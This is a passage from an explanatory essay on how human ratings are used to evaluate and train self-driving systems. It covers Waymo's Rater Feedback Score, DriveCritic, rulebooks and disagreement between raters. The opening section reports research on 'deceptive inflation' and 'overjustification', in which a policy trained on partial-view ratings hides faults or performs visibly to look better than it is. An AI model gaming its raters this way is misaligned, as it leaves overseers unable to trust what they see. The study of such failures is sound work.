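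Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse such cases mathematically. Their rater sees only part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses according to the expected score. Suppose the rater compares forward-facing camera footage of two cars squeezing past parked vehicles. The careful car scores 8 points. The hasty one scores 9 for its speed but scrapes a mirror out of view, which should lose it 10 points and leave it with −1. If the rater assumes that one pass in 20 ends in a scrape, they deduct half a point from each car and compare 7.5 with 8.5. By the choice formula, they prefer the hasty car 73% of the time, and asking more raters would only make this wrong answer more certain.

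Lang and colleagues call this failure *deceptive inflation*, because the policy looks better than it is. They also define *overjustification*, in which a policy takes extra steps to look good. For example, a car might brake sharply for every pedestrian on the pavement so that viewers can see it has detected them. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on the choices of such raters always produces at least one of these failures.

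The proposed remedy is to model what the raters can't see. If the designer knows what that is and accounts for it, the raters' choices are sometimes enough to recover the true score, up to a constant. In other realistic cases, several different scores fit the choices equally well, and no number of comparisons can show which is correct. For a simulated car, it would be simpler to show raters the hidden facts, since the simulator records every contact.

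Raters sometimes can't judge a behavior even when they can see all of it. Yu and colleagues left out a robot dog that had to follow changing commands because people couldn't tell from a video whether it was obeying. With the running humanoid, a volunteer picked a robot with a speed of 4.5 over one with a speed of 5.9 because the two ran in slightly different directions. The search still reached a final speed of 7.0 over the next rounds. Training raters can help with such errors, though it would be better to measure speed directly. Christiano and colleagues had their Atari raters play each game for five minutes before judging it.

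### What people judge in a clip

Christiano and colleagues' choice formula assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), also led by Knox, proposes that people instead judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible from the same starting point.

Suppose the town car loses one point per second until it reaches the station, and two clips each show two seconds of driving. The car starts ten seconds from the station in both clips. In the first, it drives towards the station and ends eight seconds away, while in the second it drives away and ends twelve seconds away. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose between them at random. The first clip has a regret of 0, because the car could not have done better. The second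 has a regret of 4, because the car used two seconds and ended two seconds further away. If regret replaces summed reward, the choice formula gives the first clip a 98% chance of being chosen, which is surely closer to what people would do.

Whether raters judge the outcome or the decision matters for safety. If a car overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody, a rater who considers only the outcome might prefer it to a car that waits, but a rater who judges the decision would not. Judging decisions is more useful because crashes almost never appear in short clips.

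In tests with human choices, the regret model predicted the choices better than the summed-reward model did and led to better reward functions, but the tests did not cover deep neural networks. The summed-reward model remains common because it is easier to use, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible behaviour, which training is supposed to find.

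*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) asks what happens when people judge by regret and the algorithm treats their choices as summed reward. In principle the mistake can be harmless. Let V(s) be the best total reward obtainable from state s. The reward model then learns, for a move from s to s′,

r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with V as the potential, so the best policy stays the same. But this holds only if the network learns the quantity accurately, and a few hundred comparisons are unlikely to achieve that everywhere.

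Another approach is to change how people judge. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to consider only events in the clip and to ignore how the robot got into its situation, which brings their judgments closer to the summed-reward model. The 2025 paper studies how to influence people so that their choices fit whichever model the algorithm assumes. For driving, telling raters to ignore everything outside the clip could be risky, because they might learn to overlook a dangerous decision that happened to end well.

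Comparing whole runs removes much of the ambiguity. The regret model and the summed-reward model predict the same choices if both runs start in the same state, continue to the end and involve no randomness. But full runs take much longer to watch than 1.5-second clips, and traffic always involves randomness.

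## Human ratings built into driving evaluation

The volunteers who guided REvolve and the humanoid jump had to judge new policies in every round, and a new search would have needed new judgments. Some driving researchers instead collect human judgments once, store them with recorded scenes, and use them to score any later system. The stored judgments are almost as easy to reuse as a formula, but they cover only the driving that the raters saw, and a new system may drive differently.

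### Three rated paths for each rare moment

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 recorded drives, each 20 seconds long and containing something unusual, such as a construction zone during a marathon or a pedestrian falling off a scooter (Waymo, 2025). The scenes fall into eleven types, including cyclists, debris on the road, emergency vehicles and cars that cut in. From one batch of 6.4 million miles of driving, automated filters picked out 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that. Choosing scenes this way partly solves the problem that raters almost never see danger in ordinary clips.

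The ratings come from a three-step process:

1. A labeller watches the recording and marks the moment when the event is visible and the car has begun to respond.
2. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and keeps a varied set of usually fewer than 12.
3. Trained raters pick three of these, at least one of which must be good, and score each from 0 to 10.

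Every path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They can deduct more when a path has several faults. The best path in each scene scored at least 6, but the worst often scored lower.

Waymo had to choose this rubric's weights in advance, just as it would for a formula. One unsafe action loses as many points as needless braking and slow progress combined. The raters can recognise an unsafe or needless action in a scene that a program can't interpret. They also have some hindsight, because their software shows what everyone else on the road did next.

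Xu and colleagues found two existing measures inadequate for such scenes. Distance from the recorded path treats one of several reasonable paths as the only right one. The NAVSIM score requires annotating the position of every object, which is impractical for a flock of birds. It also penalises a car for leaving the road, even when that is the safest way to avoid a crash.

### Scoring a new path

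Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares a new path with the three rated ones at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Each rated path has a rectangle around it at each moment, called a trust region. A new path inside the rectangle gets the full rating s. Outside it, the score is

s × 0.1^(m − 1),

where m is the larger of two ratios: the lengthwise error divided by the lengthwise tolerance, and the sideways error divided by the sideways tolerance. At 3 seconds the tolerances are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways, and at 5 seconds they are 7.2 and 1.8 metres. They apply in full at speeds of 11 metres per second or more. Below 1.4 metres per second they are half as large, and in between, Waymo multiplies them by

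0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / 9.6,

where v is the rated path's initial speed. The RFS takes the best of the three results at each moment and averages the two moments. The minimum is normally 4.

Suppose the town car approaches a parked delivery van at 6.2 metres per second (about 22 km/h). The multiplier is then 0.75, so the lengthwise tolerances are 3 metres and 5.4 metres. The raters gave 10 to a path that overtakes promptly, 8 to one that stops behind the van, and 6 to one that overtakes late and too close. A new system follows the line of the best path but drives more slowly, so it is 3.6 metres behind that path after 3 seconds and 8.1 metres behind after 5. If the other rated paths are too far away to matter, the calculation is:

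- At 3 seconds, m = 3.6 / 3 = 1.2, and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3.
- At 5 seconds, m = 8.1 / 5.4 = 1.5, and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.2.
- The average is about 4.7.

A system that stopped behind the van would score 8, although it might end up almost 20 metres from the best path. Distance from the best path would rank the two systems the other way round. The RFS can therefore give credit for a second reasonable manoeuvre.

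However, the 4.7 for the slow overtaking came from the formula, and a human rater might well have given it 9. The formula assumes that quality falls quickly with distance from a rated path, so a plan gets the minimum score of 4 if it exceeds the tolerances of a path rated 10 by about 40% or more. In one of Waymo's examples, a car swerves to avoid an oncoming motorcycle, as the raters wanted, but still loses points for its distance from the lane edge. The supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), describes this distance as more conservative than the rated path's.

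The RFS also evaluates the car's planned position only at 3 and 5 seconds. A car that brakes violently or clips a cyclist after two seconds loses no points if its plan puts it in the right places at those times.

### Rankings by rating and by distance

Waymo's leaderboard ranks systems by Rater Feedback Score (RFS) and breaks ties by average distance error (ADE). According to Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the leaderboard measures ADE from the path that human raters scored highest, so the tie-breaker also depends on human judgment.

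Xu and colleagues compared distance error with RFS across 19 submissions and found only a mild correlation. WayNet had one of the lowest distance errors but a lower RFS than most. HMVLM ranked near the top on RFS despite a higher distance error than many.

The two measures agree better among ten systems that *GGDriver* (2026) compares. They include the systems from *DriveMA* (2026) and *FROST-Drive* (2026).

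| System | RFS (higher is better) | ADE over 5 seconds, metres (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GGDriver | 8.11 | 2.68 |
| DriveMA | 8.08 | 2.66 |
| RAP | 8.04 | 2.65 |
| NTR | 8.00 | 2.76 |
| Poutine | 7.99 | 2.74 |
| IRL-VLA | 7.89 | 2.82 |
| FROST-Drive | 7.86 | 3.57 |
| DrivoR (rerun) | 7.78 | 2.96 |
| AutoVLA | 7.56 | 2.96 |
| DrivePI | 7.52 | 2.91 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order. FROST-Drive is the main exception, with the seventh-best RFS and by far the largest distance error. Its developers trained it on a version of the RFS and describe the larger distance as an expected trade-off for safer paths. Another explanation is that moving closer to a rated path doesn't raise a plan's RFS once the plan is inside the trust region. The leaderboard results aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

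Other teams also optimise for the RFS. Poutine uses it as the reward in reinforcement learning, and GGDriver learns to predict it to choose among candidate paths. Waymo keeps the test ratings secret, so they can't be memorised, but the tolerances and the minimum score are public.

Waymo held a prize competition in 2025. It is not running one in 2026, according to Waymo's *Challenges*, but the leaderboard remains open. The highest published score is 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), which adjusts how strongly a driving model's written reasoning influences its path. *GGDriver* omits this result from its comparison. The top scores are very close. If scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points across scenes, an average over the 1,505 test scenes has a standard error of about 0.05, although comparing systems on the same scenes reduces the uncertainty in the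 difference between them.

Waymo has also checked the ratings in simulation. A simulated car followed each rated path exactly while other vehicles reacted to it, and researchers scored the results on closed-loop measures such as collisions, leaving the road and progress. The raters' favourite path was also the best by these measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the path with the best distance-error score. *WOD-E2E* concludes that the RFS is a reliable proxy for closed-loop safety. But the car drove only paths that people had rated, so the experiment did not test how the RFS scores new ones. It also used formulas to check the human ratings, although one argument for the ratings is that formulas are unreliable in such scenes.

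### A model trained as judge

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, collected people's choices between two paths and trained a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to make similar choices in new scenes. They looked for scenes where NAVSIM's extended score, EPDMS, was likely to misjudge the context. In the two common kinds they found, a driver has a good reason either to leave the middle of the lane, such as passing a stopped vehicle, or to make slow progress.

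The weights in the score explain the first kind. Lane keeping counts for 2 out of 16 and progress for 5, so leaving the middle of the lane lowers the score as much as losing 40% of the possible progress. Suppose a driver swings around a stopped van and gets 0.95 for progress and 0 for lane keeping. If every other term is perfect, the total is (4.75 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.86. A car that stays in its lane behind the van, with a progress score of 0.6, scores higher, at (3 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.88.

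The dataset has 5,730 pairs, each with the recorded human drive and an artificial alternative. On the 1,166 test pairs, the methods agreed with the human label as follows.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without extra training | 48.0% |
| GPT-5, without extra training | 55.2% |
| Conventional image classifier, trained on the pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on the pairs) | 76.0% |

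Song and colleagues chose pairs on which they expected EPDMS to fail, so its low figure does not estimate how often it is wrong in general. They also seem to have left out the score's filter, which ignores violations of rules that the human driver also broke. The filter would have let the driver who swings around the van win.

The human labels behind the judge's 76% agreement came from one person, the paper's main author, who has more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving. He discarded pairs that were too ambiguous, and nobody measured whether a second rater would have agreed with him. He preferred the human drive in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so always choosing the human drive would have matched his labels 78% of the time, slightly more often than the trained judge did. That rule is useless for comparing two new systems, and the judge isn't told which path is human, but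 the judge may have learned mostly to recognise what human paths look like.

The training labels make this more likely. For the lane-keeping pairs, Song and colleagues assumed that the human drive was better. GPT-5 labeled the progress pairs, following instructions based on the author's guidelines. With those instructions, it agreed with the author on 82% of the progress pairs in the test set, so written instructions could evidently capture much of his judgment.

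The judge also changed its verdict on 18% of the pairs when Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two paths. A designer could run the judge on both orders and treat a contradiction as a tie. Because the judge sees only a single moment, it can make mistakes about things that change, such as traffic lights.

### Ranked rules

Human comparisons can also test a formula written without them. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) does this for a *rulebook*, which ranks traffic rules by importance instead of weighting them. Experts at Motional, a self-driving car company, wrote and ranked 14 rules without access to the crowd's choices. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users comes first, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles and staying on the road. The speed limit and lane keeping are at the bottom.

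The rulebook compares two drives by the most important rule each one breaks. The drive whose most important broken rule ranks lower is better. If that rule is the same for both, the drive with the smaller violation is better. Violations of different rules are never added into one score, so nobody has to decide how many seconds of speeding are as bad as a scratch. A few rules have no order between them, such as keeping clear of vehicles on the left and on the right. Because of this, and because some drives broke no rules, the rulebook could not rank 118 of the 1,682 pairs in the study.

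Helou and colleagues recruited 65 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, each of whom had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. The participants watched pairs of simulated drives through the same traffic and picked the more reasonable one, making 40,560 choices in total. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to combine the choices into one judgment per pair.

| Method | Agreement with the crowd's verdict |
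|---|---|
| Decision tree fitted to the choices | 76.4% |
| Rulebook, with a decision tree for the pairs it can't rank | 78.4% |
| Weighted sum of violations, fitted to the choices | 79.1% |
| Random forest fitted to the choices | 82.3% |
| Median human rater | 84.1% |

The rulebook did almost as well as a weighted sum whose weights came from the crowd's choices. It is also safer in at least one respect. In a pair where a car hits either a pedestrian or a vehicle, the rulebook ranked hitting the vehicle as better, and 29 of 34 raters agreed, but the weighted sum and the random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian as better.

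A strict order can't weigh a large violation of one rule against a small violation of a more important one. In another pair, one car passes much too close to a vehicle on its right, while the other strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 raters preferred the car that strayed, but the rulebook rated the other car better because driving on the correct side ranks above keeping clearance. It would also rank a car that speeds past a school above one that touches a parked car at walking pace. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations below some threshold, but someone would have to choose that threshold or learn it from data.

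The rulebook also scores a drive by what happened, so a reckless car that happens to miss everyone may break only minor rules. None of the 14 rules covers progress, so a car that stayed parked would probably break no rule, and no other drive could beat it. These gaps did not matter much in the experiment, which compared cars already driving through the same scene in sunny weather, without traffic lights or bicycles.

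### Disagreement between raters

The median rater disagreed with the majority on about one pair in six, even though each rater's own votes counted toward the majority. On 45% of the pairs, more than 90% of raters made the same choice, and on 11% the majority was 60% or smaller. Some of this disagreement is noise, because the videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred. But Helou and colleagues also expected raters to have different preferences, and they deliberately included difficult trade-offs.

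Automated methods did worst where people disagreed most. The rulebook with its decision tree matched the majority preference on 57% of the most evenly split pairs, compared with 87% of the clearest ones. Errors on evenly split pairs matter less, because if 55 people in 100 prefer one drive, a metric that ranks the other higher still matches the preference of 45 of them. An accuracy figure that counts every pair equally ignores this difference, and a dataset that stores only the winner doesn't record how close the vote was.

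Waymo's formula uses one score per path, regardless of what other raters might have thought, and DriveCritic removed the hardest cases. Both choices make a metric simpler to use, but they hide disagreement and make its results look more certain than they are.

### The driving style people prefer

Many driving metrics use a recorded human drive as the standard, on the assumption that people want a car to drive as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove the car themselves, and in a later session rode as passengers in four cars: an aggressive one, a defensive one, one that replayed another student's driving, and one that, without their knowledge, replayed their own.

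On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, as measured by features such as the gap to the car ahead and the speed in turns. On each task, at least 80% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but about half or more were wrong about which style that was. One student complained that a car left more room than they would have, but it was replaying their own driving.

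The study was small, most of the students were under 25, and the simulator did not move, which may have affected how fast the cars seemed. The preference for caution varied by situation and was significant in only two of the four tasks. The results still suggest that recordings of human driving are a doubtful guide to what passengers want, and that asking people to describe their preferred style may not help much either. Having them compare rides is a more direct way to learn what they prefer.

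Ratings may also depend on the rater's role. Waymo's raters look at paths on a screen and deduct points for overly conservative braking, whereas the students in Basu and colleagues' study judged how the ride felt to a passenger. A cyclist beside the car might prefer something else. A stored set of ratings therefore reflects one group's point of view and one set of instructions, and a designer who wants to change either has to collect new ratings.

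### Paths no rater has scored

Waymo's minimum score applies when a system does something the raters never considered. According to *SimWAM* (2026), a plan can score below 4 only if it stays inside the trust region of one rated path at both moments and the raters disliked that path. A plan that copies a path rated 2 therefore normally scores 2, while one that strays just outside that path's trust region scores 4, even if it is equally dangerous.

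Most plans that get the minimum score are far from every rated path. In one of Waymo's examples, the rated paths either stay in the lane or change lanes, and the new system drives fast between the two. In another, the rated paths all turn left and the system turns right. These plans may well deserve low scores, but the formula would also give the minimum score of 4 to an excellent manoeuvre that resembles none of the three rated paths.

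Suppose that two systems each match a path rated 9 in 90% of scenes. In the remaining 10%, one finds a better solution than any the raters saw, and the other drives into something in a way they did not consider. Both systems average

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5.

A third system that copies a path rated 9 in every scene scores 9. The penalty for a better solution is therefore half a point, more than three times the gap between Poutine's 2025 score and the best published score in 2026.

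A trained judge can evaluate a new path, but in every pair in the DriveCritic dataset, both paths had perfect scores for everything except lane keeping and progress. So the judge had no training examples in which a car caused a collision or ran a red light, and its 76% agreement doesn't show that it would recognise either. A rulebook can score any path, but only for faults its writers anticipated. Helou and colleagues found from the crowd's choices that their rulebook lacked rules for comfort and for giving way at pedestrian crossings.

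The simplest way to fix the RFS would be to have people rate the plans that fall outside every trust region. If a new system's plans did so in 10% of the test scenes, it would need about 150 extra ratings. Waymo could add these plans to the stored set, but that would also raise some older systems' scores, so it would have to recalculate the whole leaderboard each time.
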